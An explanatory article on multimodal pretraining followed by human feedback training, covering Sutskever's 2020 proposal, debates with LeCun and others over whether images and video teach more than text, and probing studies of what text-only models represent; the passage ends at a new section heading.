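# Multimodal pretraining for a broad world representation, and human feedback training after it

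## What are the two stages, and who proposed combining them?

Multimodal pretraining followed by training on human feedback is a plan for building AI models in two stages. Engineers first train a neural network to predict a very large body of text, images and video, in the hope that it forms a fuller internal picture of the world than text alone would give. People then judge the network's outputs, and engineers use those judgments to train it further to produce what people asked for. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, proposed combining these two stages, neither of which he invented, in a short essay at the end of 2020, *Ilya Sutskever: OpenAI's co-founder on building multimodal AI models*.

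### Pretraining and what it leaves in the network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that Sutskever had in view in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of adjusting them. The network takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next item. The training program looks up what the text really has at that place and shifts each parameter slightly, in the direction that would have made the real continuation more probable. It repeats this over an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. For each prediction, the quantity that the program tries to reduce is

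loss = −ln p(next token | the tokens before it)

The loss is about 0.7 if the network gave the correct token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct token.

A token is the unit that a model reads or predicts. In text, it is usually a short word or part of a word. For images, engineers typically divide each image into small patches and turn each patch into a token, which is either a vector (a list of numbers) or a code from a fixed list. A video is a sequence of such images. A multimodal model handles more than one of these kinds of data, called modalities. A model that accepts images may not have learned from them in pretraining, because engineers can also add vision to a finished language model. A base model is the network after pretraining, before any training on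 how to behave.

A network trained to predict text can learn more than which words follow which. Sutskever described an early example to NVIDIA's head, Jensen Huang, in a conversation that Thompson (2023) transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. OpenAI researchers had trained a small network only to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews, and they found that a single artificial neuron in it tracked the review's sentiment. A network's world representation consists of information of this sort, about objects, places, people and processes. It includes information that the outputs don't use, so a network can hold a fact internally and still output a false statement.

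A world model is narrower than a world representation. It predicts the next state of an environment from its present state and an action (State<sub>t</sub> + Action → State<sub>t+1</sub>). In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), for example, a network receives four frames of video and a movement described in ordinary text, and predicts what the camera will see next. The neuron in the review network is not a world model because it does not predict the consequences of an action. Sutskever used the phrase more loosely when he told Huang that a network which predicts internet text accurately is learning "a world model". By the stricter definition, he was describing a world representation.

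### Why a base model continues text instead of answering

A base model often responds to a question with something other than an answer. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the example prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with similar requests to explain gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training, answered that people went to the moon, took pictures of what they saw and sent them back to earth for everyone to see.

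GPT-3's continuation was reasonable for the task it had learned. A line like that prompt could well come from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage." Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) likewise write in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that predicting the next token of a webpage is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Making the network bigger improves its predictions but doesn't change its goal.

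OpenAI chose the moon-landing pair to present its new model, so the pair illustrates the gap but doesn't measure it. GPT-3's failure here also doesn't prove that it lacked the information. Ouyang and colleagues noted that GPT-3 could perform some of the tasks on which InstructGPT did well, such as answering questions about code, but needed more careful prompting. InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 in its further training, which used answers written by people and people's rankings of model outputs. The central method of that training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

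### The essay of December 2020

The Batch, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, published Sutskever's essay on 30 December 2020, among New Year pieces by several researchers. Sutskever began with the limits of text, which can express a great deal about the world but is incomplete, he wrote, because people live in a visual world too. He then made three predictions about models that process text and images together:

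- They would edit and generate images in response to written requests.
- They would, he hoped, understand text better because of the many images they had seen.
- If they took in data similar to what people read, see and hear, they should learn concepts in a more human way.

He called the last of these an aspiration that had "yet to be proven", and hoped to see something like it in 2021. A model could easily achieve one of the three without the others. It might draw well but read no better than before, and even a clear gain in reading would not show that its concepts resemble a person's. The essay covers only images, but more than two years later Huang asked whether a model could learn how bodies move and how physics works by watching video, and Sutskever simply said yes.

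His case for human feedback started from a different complaint. He wrote that GPT-3 and similar systems absorb their data passively and take it at face value, which is a problem when the data contain behaviour that nobody wants the model to imitate. Under RLHF, the model produces a wide variety of behaviours of its own, and human judges mark them as desirable or undesirable. He had only expressed a hope about images, but he reported that OpenAI had already found that language models learn very quickly from such feedback, and that a relatively modest number of human interactions was enough. He gave no figures for either half of the plan. He wanted images to supply what text leaves out and feedback to suppress what the model should not have copied, and he said the combination would make models "more powerful but also more trustworthy".

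Ouyang and colleagues trace RLHF to 2017 work on simple simulated robots and Atari games, and date its use for continuing and summarising text to 2019 and 2020. The essay presented it as a new method from OpenAI, but only its use on general-purpose language models was new. Sutskever told Huang that the combination goes back to two ideas from OpenAI's early days. One was that a network that compresses data very well, by learning to predict it, must extract the data's hidden structure, which led to the GPT series. The other was reinforcement learning, or training by reward, which OpenAI used to teach a program the strategy game Dota 2 by having it play against itself. He said the Dota work "morphed" into RLHF, and that RLHF on top of a GPT model gave ChatGPT.

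Human feedback training reached the public before visual training did. InstructGPT, which OpenAI announced in January 2022, was a text-only model trained with human feedback. GPT-4, released in March 2023, could also take images as input, and its training included several forms of reinforcement learning.

### The division of labour

Two interviews from March 2023 contain the clearest statement of what each stage is for. Huang and Sutskever recorded theirs the day after GPT-4's launch. According to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), the company's account of the talk, Sutskever said that in the first stage the network learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and that this text is a projection of the world. The second stage "is where we communicate to the neural network what we want", including guardrails. In Thompson's transcript, Sutskever also said that pretraining does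 not specify how the network should behave, and that the second stage does not teach it new knowledge.

The other interviewer was Craig Smith, a former New York Times correspondent, whose podcast Eye on A.I. (2023) released the conversation on 15 March. In Smith's edited transcript, HackerNoon's *An Interview With Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*, Sutskever says that in pretraining "you want to learn everything about the world", whereas with human feedback "we care about the outputs". He says that a language model is great for learning about the world but a little less great at producing good outputs, and that human teachers work on that weakness.

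Smith doubted that an army of human trainers was an efficient way to teach a model about the reality behind its language. Sutskever replied that pretrained models "already know everything they need to know about the underlying reality" and that the trainers were there to make the models' behaviour reliable.

If this strong claim is true, a chatbot's wrong answers are mostly failures to use information that its network already has, and better feedback could fix them. That would explain why Sutskever thought there was a good chance that feedback would end hallucination, the fluent statement of falsehoods. If the claim is false for some subject, such as how objects move, even a lot of feedback on outputs would be an inefficient substitute for better pretraining data, and images and video are the natural place to look for that data.

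Sutskever backed the claim with reasoning about prediction and with examples, but not with a test of what feedback can teach. OpenAI had offered one argument for it a year earlier, when it wrote that its procedure had a limited ability to teach new capabilities because it used less than 2 percent of the compute and data that went into pretraining. That is a sensible reason to expect little new knowledge from feedback, though a small budget does not mean the model learned nothing from it.

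Sutskever had become more cautious about images. In 2020 he held that text was incomplete and that images would make a model's concepts more human. In 2023 he told Smith that learning from several kinds of data is "not necessary" but "most definitely useful", and pointed out that text-only networks learn even which colours are similar. He gave Huang two reasons for adding vision: it is useful for a model to see, and a model learns more about the world from images and text than from text alone. He called the second argument powerful but less clear-cut than it may seem, and described the relation between text and vision as "more of an exchange rate" than a matter of possible and impossible. On this view, images would mostly reduce the amount of text a model needs, although he still expected them to teach it some things that text does not capture.

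The term "human feedback" was already imprecise by then, because Sutskever told both interviewers that the human teachers worked with AI, and told Smith that the AI tools did most of the work. His later comments concern reinforcement learning more broadly. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he said that nobody had to choose the data for pretraining because it used everything, whereas people who do reinforcement learning must decide what to train for.

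### Practice in 2026

By 2026 human feedback had become one part of post-training, which covers all training after pretraining. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), the report on Naver's multimodal reasoning model, describes supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic behaviour (carrying out tasks over several steps) and agreement with human preferences. Developers often don't use human judgements when a program can check the answer. Arcee's engineers, in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), prefer automatic checks where possible and use a learned reward model, a network that scores outputs, for prompts with no clear right answer. Mellum 2's developers had a programmatic check for every prompt in their reinforcement learning data, so they used no RLHF at that stage. One reason the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) gives is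 that noise from a reward model could otherwise dominate the training signal. Developers can also do "preference optimisation" without human preferences. It is the first of five reinforcement learning steps in NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), a model for text, images and video, and for that step the engineers labelled candidate answers to visual tasks as good or bad according to whether the outcome was correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' handbook, still divides the work much as Sutskever did, with knowledge coming from pretraining and "taste" from preference tuning, but adds that developers who train on checkable tasks often skip preference tuning entirely.

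## Why expect images and video to teach more about the world than text?

Besides Sutskever's complaint that text is incomplete, researchers who favour visual training argue that a network can't predict data well without modelling what produced it, that good text is running out, and that a small child learns from far more visual input than speech. These arguments vary in strength, and the one about prediction supports training on text almost as well as training on images.

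### Prediction and the process behind the data

In the conversation with Huang titled *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*, Sutskever argued that predicting the next word better means understanding the text better. His example was a detective novel. On the last page, the detective is about to announce the criminal's name, and the network has to predict it. A network that gives the right name a high probability must have kept track of the clues and characters.

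The same reasoning applies to video. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for twelve years and now chairs AMI Labs, a company building world models, worked on video prediction for years before language models took off. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he recalls the hope that a system that learned to predict what happens next in a video would understand that the world is three-dimensional and that objects move independently.

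This argument doesn't justify the word "must", because training rewards whatever lowers the loss, and a shortcut may lower it just as well as an understanding of the process. Benjamin Spiegel, a doctoral candidate at Brown University, makes this objection in *AGI Is Not Multimodal* (The Gradient, 2025). His example is the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". A network could reject it because it has information about the sizes of fridges and apples. It could also reject it by treating "the fridge" and "the apple" as two separate grammatical categories, with a rule that allows them in only one order. Given enough text, a network could learn a huge number of such rules and predict well without any information about size.

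Evidence from the board game Othello is mixed. Researchers trained a transformer, the type of network behind the GPT models, only on sequences of legal moves, and could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity. But The Gradient also cites an analysis which found that the network had learned rules that fail in some games, such as treating square B4 as empty if B4 does not appear before A4 in the list of moves. Spiegel adds that Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves determine the whole board. A written description does not necessarily determine a physical scene.

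Video also allows shortcuts, since a network can predict much of the next frame by copying the present one. The prediction argument is a reason to expect a network trained on any rich body of data to learn some model of the underlying process, but it is not a reason to prefer images to text. To justify that preference, one has to show that text lacks something.

### What text leaves out

*Beyond Language Modeling* calls text "a lossy compression of reality", which means nobody can recover the full scene from its description. Its introduction compares language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see shadows on a wall but never the objects that cast them. It lists physics, geometry and causality among the things that text captures poorly.

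In 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun gave the example of imagining a water bottle and then imagining it rotated by 90 degrees. People do this without words, and hardly anyone would write down the result. He thought a system could probably build a world model by prediction, but most probably not by predicting words, because "there's just not enough information there".

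Images leave out information too. A photograph of the bottle does not show what it weighs, who left it there or whether the liquid is safe to drink, and one sentence can supply any of these. Most information about dates, laws and people's reasons is also in text. The missing-information argument is therefore a good reason to add images to text, but a poor reason to replace text with them. Its strength for a particular fact depends on whether text omits that fact entirely or just mentions it rarely.

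### Sutskever's exchange rate

Sutskever's exchange rate between text and vision rests on that difference, and colour is his main example. A text-only network represents each word as a vector, its embedding, and researchers can measure which embeddings lie close together. Purple lies closer to blue than to red, and red lies closer to orange than to purple. His explanation to Huang was that visual information "slowly leaks in through text". A sighted learner perceives the differences between colours at once, whereas a text-only network gets to them long after it has learned grammar. (Knowing which colours are similar is still some way from being able to pick out a red object in a picture.)

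A network can learn slowly and still learn a lot because it gets so much text. Sutskever estimated that a person hears one or two billion words in a lifetime, which makes other sources of information very important to people. LeCun (2026) puts a typical language model's training text at about 20 trillion words, at least 10,000 times what a person hears in a lifetime.

A small example shows how an exchange rate between captions and images would work. Suppose that every scene contains one object, which has one of four colours and stands in one of eight positions, with all combinations equally likely. It takes 2 bits to specify the colour and 3 bits to specify the position, so a scene holds 5 bits, and an image shows all of them. People who write captions for these scenes always name the colour, but they give the position only one time in eight, at random. The average caption then carries

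2 + (1/8 × 3) = 2.375 bits.

A caption is as good as an image for learning about colour. For position, a network that needs 1,000 observations can get them from 1,000 images or from about 8,000 captions. A developer with trillions of words of text can easily supply eight times as many captions as images.

Now suppose that each object is also either rough or smooth, and that nobody ever mentions this or anything from which a reader could infer it. The network can't learn which objects are rough from any number of captions. More text can substitute for images only for facts that leave some trace in the text.

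It also matters which positions the writers mention. Suppose they mention position only when the object is on the floor, which is one of the eight positions. They still mention position in one caption out of eight, and the average caption carries more information about position than before, about 0.54 bits instead of 0.375, because a caption that omits the position now rules out the floor. But however many captions the network reads, they never distinguish the other seven positions from one another. Real writers tend to mention what is unusual and skip what everyone can see, so they can write about a subject often and still leave out the ordinary facts about it.

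One sentence in the *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* transcript seems to contradict the exchange-rate view: "There are things which are impossible to learn from text only." It comes right after Sutskever says that he would not call the matter a binary, and right before he returns to the exchange rate. The full stop before "There" is probably a mistake. Without it, he is denying that such things exist, which fits both his colour example and the sentence that follows. Speech-recognition software produced the transcript and an editor corrected it by hand, so such a slip would not be surprising. In the Smith interview, he says unambiguously that some things are much easier to learn from images, but that a network can still learn them from text, "just more slowly".

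The example with rough and smooth objects shows that Sutskever's claim can't be true of every fact, as he acknowledged when he spoke to Huang. It is more plausible for facts that people have some reason to write about.

### Meaning and form

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that no amount of text is enough for a system to learn meaning. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they define form as the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between those forms and something outside language, such as what a speaker intends to convey. A system that learns from form alone has no access to anything outside language, so they conclude that it cannot learn the relation.

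They illustrate this with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the messages and eventually impersonates one of the islanders. This works for small talk. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never come across a bear or a stick, so it can't give useful advice.

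Someone who shares Sutskever's view can reply that the octopus had too little text. The islanders had never discussed bears, whereas the internet holds many accounts of bear attacks and of what people did about them. If so, the octopus fails for the same reason that a network fails to learn about roughness in the example above. Bender and Koller could answer that even excellent advice about bears would only be well-chosen form. The dispute is then largely about the word "meaning", and better answers from a model won't settle it. Researchers can separately test how much usable information about the world text-only models can extract from text.

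They allow that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its data connected language to something outside language, so their argument is not an objection to multimodal training. A reader who accepts their view has a stronger reason to add images than Sutskever does, because he sees images mainly as a faster way to learn about the world.

### The supply of text

Sutskever's exchange rate assumes that developers can get more text when they need it. *Beyond Language Modeling* disputes this in its introduction, which describes high-quality text as "finite and approaching exhaustion" and the visual world as an endless stream of data.

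Huang had raised the same worry in 2023. He recalled an estimate, which he was not sure was right, that the world had between 4 and 20 trillion useful tokens of language to train on. Sutskever replied that there was probably more data than people realise, and training sets have since outgrown Huang's range, which supports that answer. In *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) put a typical training set at 10 trillion tokens, and in September 2025 he put it at 30 trillion (LeCun, 2025). But no finite stock of text can keep up with a threefold rise every two years, and Sutskever now seems to share Huang's worry. *Beyond Language Modeling* cites him, from 2025, for the claim that text is running out. The paper relies on that citation and does not count how much text remains, so it is uncertain when text will run out.

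By LeCun's figures, people upload 16,000 hours of video to YouTube every half hour. A large supply does not make video good teaching material, however, and *Beyond Language Modeling* also found that vision needs considerably more training data than language does, which uses up part of the surplus. The supply argument mostly changes what images and video should be compared with. While new text is abundant, a developer can ask whether an hour of video teaches a model more than an equally expensive batch of new text. Once new text runs out, the video only has to teach more than a second pass over the old text, or than text that another AI model wrote.

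### How much a child sees

LeCun's best-known argument compares a language model's training text with what a child has seen by age four. He has presented it in lecture slides for several years, and his figures have changed a lot.

| | January 2024 | September 2025 and April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training text | 10 trillion tokens | 30 trillion tokens |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| Total text | 2.0 × 10<sup>13</sup> bytes | 0.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes |
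| Child's waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second in each fibre | about 10 | about 1 |
| Total seen by the child | 1.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> bytes | 1.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> bytes |
| Child's total divided by text total | about 50 | about 1.2 |

In his 2024 slides, LeCun concluded that the child had seen 50 times more data than the model. In the later ones, the child has seen only about a fifth more. Larger training sets account for some of the change, but most of it comes from LeCun's estimate of how much data one nerve fibre carries, which fell by a factor of ten. That estimate is too uncertain to show whether the child or the model has taken in more raw data. LeCun's own wording has softened, at least in *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, The Next Web's report on a talk he gave in Paris, which says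 the child has taken in "about the same amount".

The comparison between what a child sees and what a child hears depends much less on these estimates. *AI Learning Efficiency*, an essay on a Wellesley College computer science site, sets an upper limit on the words a child hears by assuming 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, a rate it calls "ludicrously high". That would be about 105 million words after four years, or about half a gigabyte at the 4.5 bytes per word implied by LeCun's figures. The child's eyes have delivered more than 200,000 times as much data by then. Four-year-olds know a lot about what falls, spills and breaks, and it is hard to believe they learned most of it from half a gigabyte of speech.

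The number of bytes people take in is a poor measure of how much they learn, though. At LeCun's current rate, a child who stares at a blank wall for an hour takes in 7.2 gigabytes, about fifteen times as much as all the speech in that calculation, and learns next to nothing. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman raised a version of this objection, telling LeCun that language is already heavily compressed, so a byte of text may contain much more information than a byte of vision. LeCun did not dispute the compression, but answered that people carry out most physical tasks with mental models that have little to do with language. He acknowledged that philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether intelligence needs physical grounding. In the Paris talk, he granted that video is redundant but said it is full of information about how the world works.

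People blind from birth are another difficulty for the argument. They miss nearly all of these bytes and still understand solid objects, gravity and space, presumably in large part through touch and movement. A child clearly needs some experience beyond words, but it does not have to be visual.

### Whether to predict every pixel

LeCun wants machines to learn from video, but he thinks predicting it pixel by pixel is the wrong method. A language model can give a probability to every token in its finite list, but there are far too many possible video frames to list. Even for a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

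Most of the detail is also unpredictable. In the Lex Fridman Podcast, LeCun described a camera panning across a room. A system might predict that a wall and a light will come into view, but not the painting on the wall or the texture of the carpet. If training penalises the average error in each pixel, the system does best by blending all the possibilities into a blur. LeCun said he and his colleagues at Meta had worked on video prediction for about ten years. He called their attempts to learn good image features by having networks reconstruct damaged pictures "essentially a complete failure", because the same architecture learned much better features from labelled images. He favours training a network to predict an abstract representation of the missing part that leaves out unpredictable details.

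Smith asked Sutskever about LeCun's proposal in 2023, and Sutskever disagreed with the claim about probabilities. The next page of a book could also take an astronomical number of forms, he said, and language models handle that without trouble. They can do so because they never compare whole pages. They predict one token at a time, and the probabilities multiply:

p(page) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × p(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

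OpenAI had applied the same method to pixels in a model called iGPT. Sutskever said it worked very well there and in the first version of DALL-E, the company's image generator.

This is a good answer to the claim that a model cannot represent so many possibilities. It doesn't answer LeCun's other complaint, that a network may spend much of its capacity on carpet texture and end up with poor features for anything else. Image generators can produce good pictures, so LeCun's claim in his 2024 slides that generative architectures do not work for images is false if it means that they can't. The open question is what a network learns about a scene while it is learning to draw it. *Beyond Language Modeling*, which LeCun co-authored, takes a middle course. Its network generates images, but by default it predicts the output of a vision encoder rather than raw pixels.

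### Learning without acting

Spiegel also objects to the idea that combining text, images and actions in one system will produce human-level general intelligence. He argues in his Gradient essay that tasks such as untying a knot or repairing a car need a physical understanding that manipulating symbols cannot provide. He doubts that developers can join the modalities properly. Early systems pushed the vectors for an image and its caption towards each other, although many different captions suit the same image. Newer systems still place everything in one shared space, but the meaning of a vector there depends on the part of the network that turns it into words or pictures, so what should be the same concept may differ between words and pictures. He would prefer one perception system for all input and one action system for all output, with the difference between reading and seeing emerging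 as the system interacts with an environment.

Much of this is compatible with multimodal pretraining. A model can fall well short of human-level intelligence and still hold more information about the world than a text-only model. Spiegel's point that descriptions don't determine physical scenes is a reason to add images. Training one network on everything from the start also provides some of the unity he asks for, but not all of it, because the network in *Beyond Language Modeling* uses a ready-made vision encoder and has some separate layers for text and for images.

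His emphasis on interaction is harder to answer. LeCun and Manyika discuss eight-month-old babies who throw toy after toy from their high chairs and watch them fall. By ten months they expect objects to fall, and a helium balloon fascinates them. These babies choose their own experiments, whereas a network trained on recorded video gets only what somebody else filmed. Footage in which two things always happen together may not reveal which causes the other.

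However, a learner can also find out how the world behaves by watching it. LeCun's counterexample is astronomy, where people learned to predict the planets' paths without being able to move a planet and see what happens. Internet video also shows many people dropping, pushing and breaking things, so a network can at least learn from experiments it did not choose.

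## How much of the world can a model learn from text alone?

Researchers have found quite a lot of information about the world, including colours, places and dates, in networks that have never processed an image. This is consistent with Sutskever's claim that visual information leaks into text. How much they find depends on the method, and the usual one, probing, can make a network seem to have learned more than it has. The amount matters for judging visual training, because images can add to a world representation only where text has left it incomplete.

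### Reading facts from a network's activity

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a new vector, and the numbers in these vectors are the model's activations. A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to read one fact from them. To look for latitude, for example, they run thousands of place names through the language model, record the activations and fit the probe to most of the names, without changing the language model itself. Then they test the probe on the names they held back. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is a weighted sum of the activations a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>n</sub>:

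predicted latitude = w<sub>1</sub>a<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>a<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>a<sub>n</sub> + b

If the probe works on new names, the activations contain information about latitude that a simple formula can extract. This doesn't prove that the language model uses the information when it writes. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes. The probe's success also doesn't prove that the model learned anything sophisticated, because even a network with random parameters passes on some information about its input, and a flexible probe may learn the rest itself. A probe's score therefore means little until researchers compare it with the same probe's score on something simpler.

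Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, ran both checks in the Othello study that Spiegel discusses. They trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 percent when they removed from the training data every game that started with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

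They then trained probes to report whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes on the trained network were wrong on at least 20 percent of squares, not much better than the roughly 27 percent for an untrained network. A slightly more complex, nonlinear probe got the error down to 1.7 percent on the trained network but never below 25 percent on the untrained one, so its accuracy depended on what the network had learned.

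To test whether the network used this information, Li and colleagues altered its activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, then checked the predicted moves against the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if the alteration had no effect. The alteration worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce.

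In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a linear probe does work on the same network if it is trained to classify each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. A failed probe may therefore mean only that the researchers looked for the fact in the wrong form.

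*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) warns that even successful probes can make a network's representation of a system look sounder than it is. The faulty rules that Spiegel points to in this network are an example. The network's training data also contained no English, so these results show little about what a network can learn from ordinary text.

### Colours, places and dates

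Sutskever uses colour as his example, and Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues had already tested the language models BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on colour in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021). They took 330 colour samples that 51 Americans had named and placed each one in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which distance corresponds to how different two colours look to people. They put colour words into plain sentences such as "the skirt is red", recorded the models' activations for each word, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the colour space.

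To control for memorisation, the researchers repeated the test with the colours shuffled and subtracted the share of the variation that the map still explained. With the sentences held constant, the best layer of BERT scored 0.76 and the best layer of ELECTRA 0.78. So these text-only models had learned a fair amount about which colours look alike.

Much simpler methods scored nearly as well. Counts of which words appear within one to three words of each colour term scored 0.70 to 0.72, and fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector, scored 0.72. Abdou and colleagues conclude that the language models encode colour "markedly better", which overstates gaps of a few hundredths on this test. They also tested two early models trained on both images and text and found no major difference, but the experiment was preliminary, so it is weak evidence against visual training. Larger text models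 did better than smaller ones, and *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes later work in which GPT-3's handling of colour terms closely matched the structure of a standard colour space.

The way people use a colour word affects how well it matches the colour space. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched less well, because in those phrases they don't describe how something looks. Words used to describe many different objects matched better. This fits Sutskever's exchange-rate view.

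In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tested whether Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta, represents locations and dates. They ran news headlines and the names of places, people and works through the models, then trained linear probes to predict each place's location and when each person died or each work or headline appeared. They scored the probes with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average value every time.

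| Names | Number | R², 7 billion parameters | R², 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

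The scores are high except for New York, where many of the places are obscure schools and bridges. But Gurnee and Tegmark saw that a probe could score high even if the model contained no map. If the model only represents which country a place is in, the probe can learn each country's latitude from its own training data and place every town at its country's centre. To test for this, they trained probes on data that left out one whole country, then tested them on that country.

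For each place, Gurnee and Tegmark measured the probe's error as the share of all places it put closer to the true location than the place itself. Guessing would give an error of 50 percent. With the largest model, the error rose from 7 percent to 16 percent when the place's country was left out of the probe's training data. The probes tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence that the model had learned the geometry itself.

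They also found single neurons that respond to location or date. Fixing the activity of one such neuron at different values changed the model's predictions of the decade in which a song, a film and a book came out. These few examples aren't a systematic test, but they suggest that the model uses some of this information. They claimed to have found only the "basic ingredients" of a world model.

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested how much of this requires a network. He reran the analysis on the world places and the historical figures, replacing Llama-2's activations with fixed word vectors, averaged over the words in each name. These vectors only summarise which words tend to appear near each other. They reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for location and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. He then used vectors for whole Wikipedia entries, so that two towns with the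 same name no longer shared a vector. These matched the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 on year of death, but only a smaller and weaker model on location.

Most of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within a country or century, every method ordered the places or people poorly. A model with a real internal map or timeline should order them better.

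*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a good explanation for why word associations capture so much about the world. It reports that how often two place names appear together depends mostly on how far apart the places are, and that the same holds for dates. It shows mathematically that this pattern alone is enough to produce map-like and timeline-like arrangements in word vectors, and finds similar arrangements in experiments on larger models.

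These results weaken the claim that Llama-2 built a map, but they strengthen the claim that text contains a good deal of geographic information, because even a crude summary of word associations recovers half or more of the variation in location. The same goes for colour. A probe can't show whether a network has organised that information into something it can reason with.

### What people sense and do

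Colours and places are favourable cases because people write about them often. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) covered more ground in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, which compares how models and people rate about 4,400 English words. The human ratings came from two large surveys. Some questions were about emotion, size or how easy a thing is to imagine. Others were about how much people experience a thing through each sense, or through actions of the hands, legs, mouth, head or torso. A typical question was how much one experiences "flower" by smelling.

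The researchers put the same questions to two models that had learned from text alone, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM, and to two that had also learned from images, GPT-4 and Gemini. (They had to ask how much "human beings" experience each thing, because the models kept replying that they had no body.)

Agreement was good for most of the questions without a sensory or motor element, lower for the senses and lowest for actions. Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with an individual person at least as well as another person did. In 16 of the 28 non-sensory comparisons (four models on seven questions), they found no sign that the model did worse. The same was true of 4 of the 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of the 20 for actions, and all six of these involved GPT-4.

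GPT-4's visual training may explain its improvement over GPT-3.5. Xu and colleagues showed that GPT-4 improved most on the questions where people's answers correlate with how visual a thing is, such as how easy it is to imagine. That relationship explained 70 percent of the variation in improvement across the 18 questions, compared with 26 percent for Gemini and PaLM.

But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI has not published enough about either model for anyone to isolate the effect of images. Some of the paper's other results also suggest a different cause. Xu and colleagues measured how far each model fell short of the agreement between two people, with 0 meaning no shortfall. GPT-3.5 scored 2.79 on taste and 2.26 on smell, while GPT-4 scored 0.05 and 0.30. Pictures carry no tastes or smells, so something else must explain at least part of the improvement.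 Xu and colleagues suggest that learning may spread from vision to related senses, but people's ratings for taste are almost unrelated to their ratings for vision. They also report that DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4.

*Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025) used the same surveys and found no advantage for multimodal models on the visual question. The results also depended heavily on the particular model. People rate "lemon" at 4.45 out of 5 for taste. GPT-4o, a multimodal model, gave it 4.49, while Gemma-2-9B, a small model from Google, gave it 0.01. Gemma's training text almost certainly mentioned that lemons are sour, so a lack of information probably doesn't explain its low rating.

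A bad rating, then, may come from how a model answers rather than from a gap in what it has learned. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, a study of ambiguous words, mentions an experiment in which further training on some of the human answers substantially improved models' ratings. If a small amount of this training is enough, the models may already have had some of the sensory information. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study by Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is already embedded in language. The low agreement on actions is still the best evidence in these studies that text leaves something out. As Xu and colleagues note, people seldom describe how their bodies move.

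### Do language and vision networks converge?

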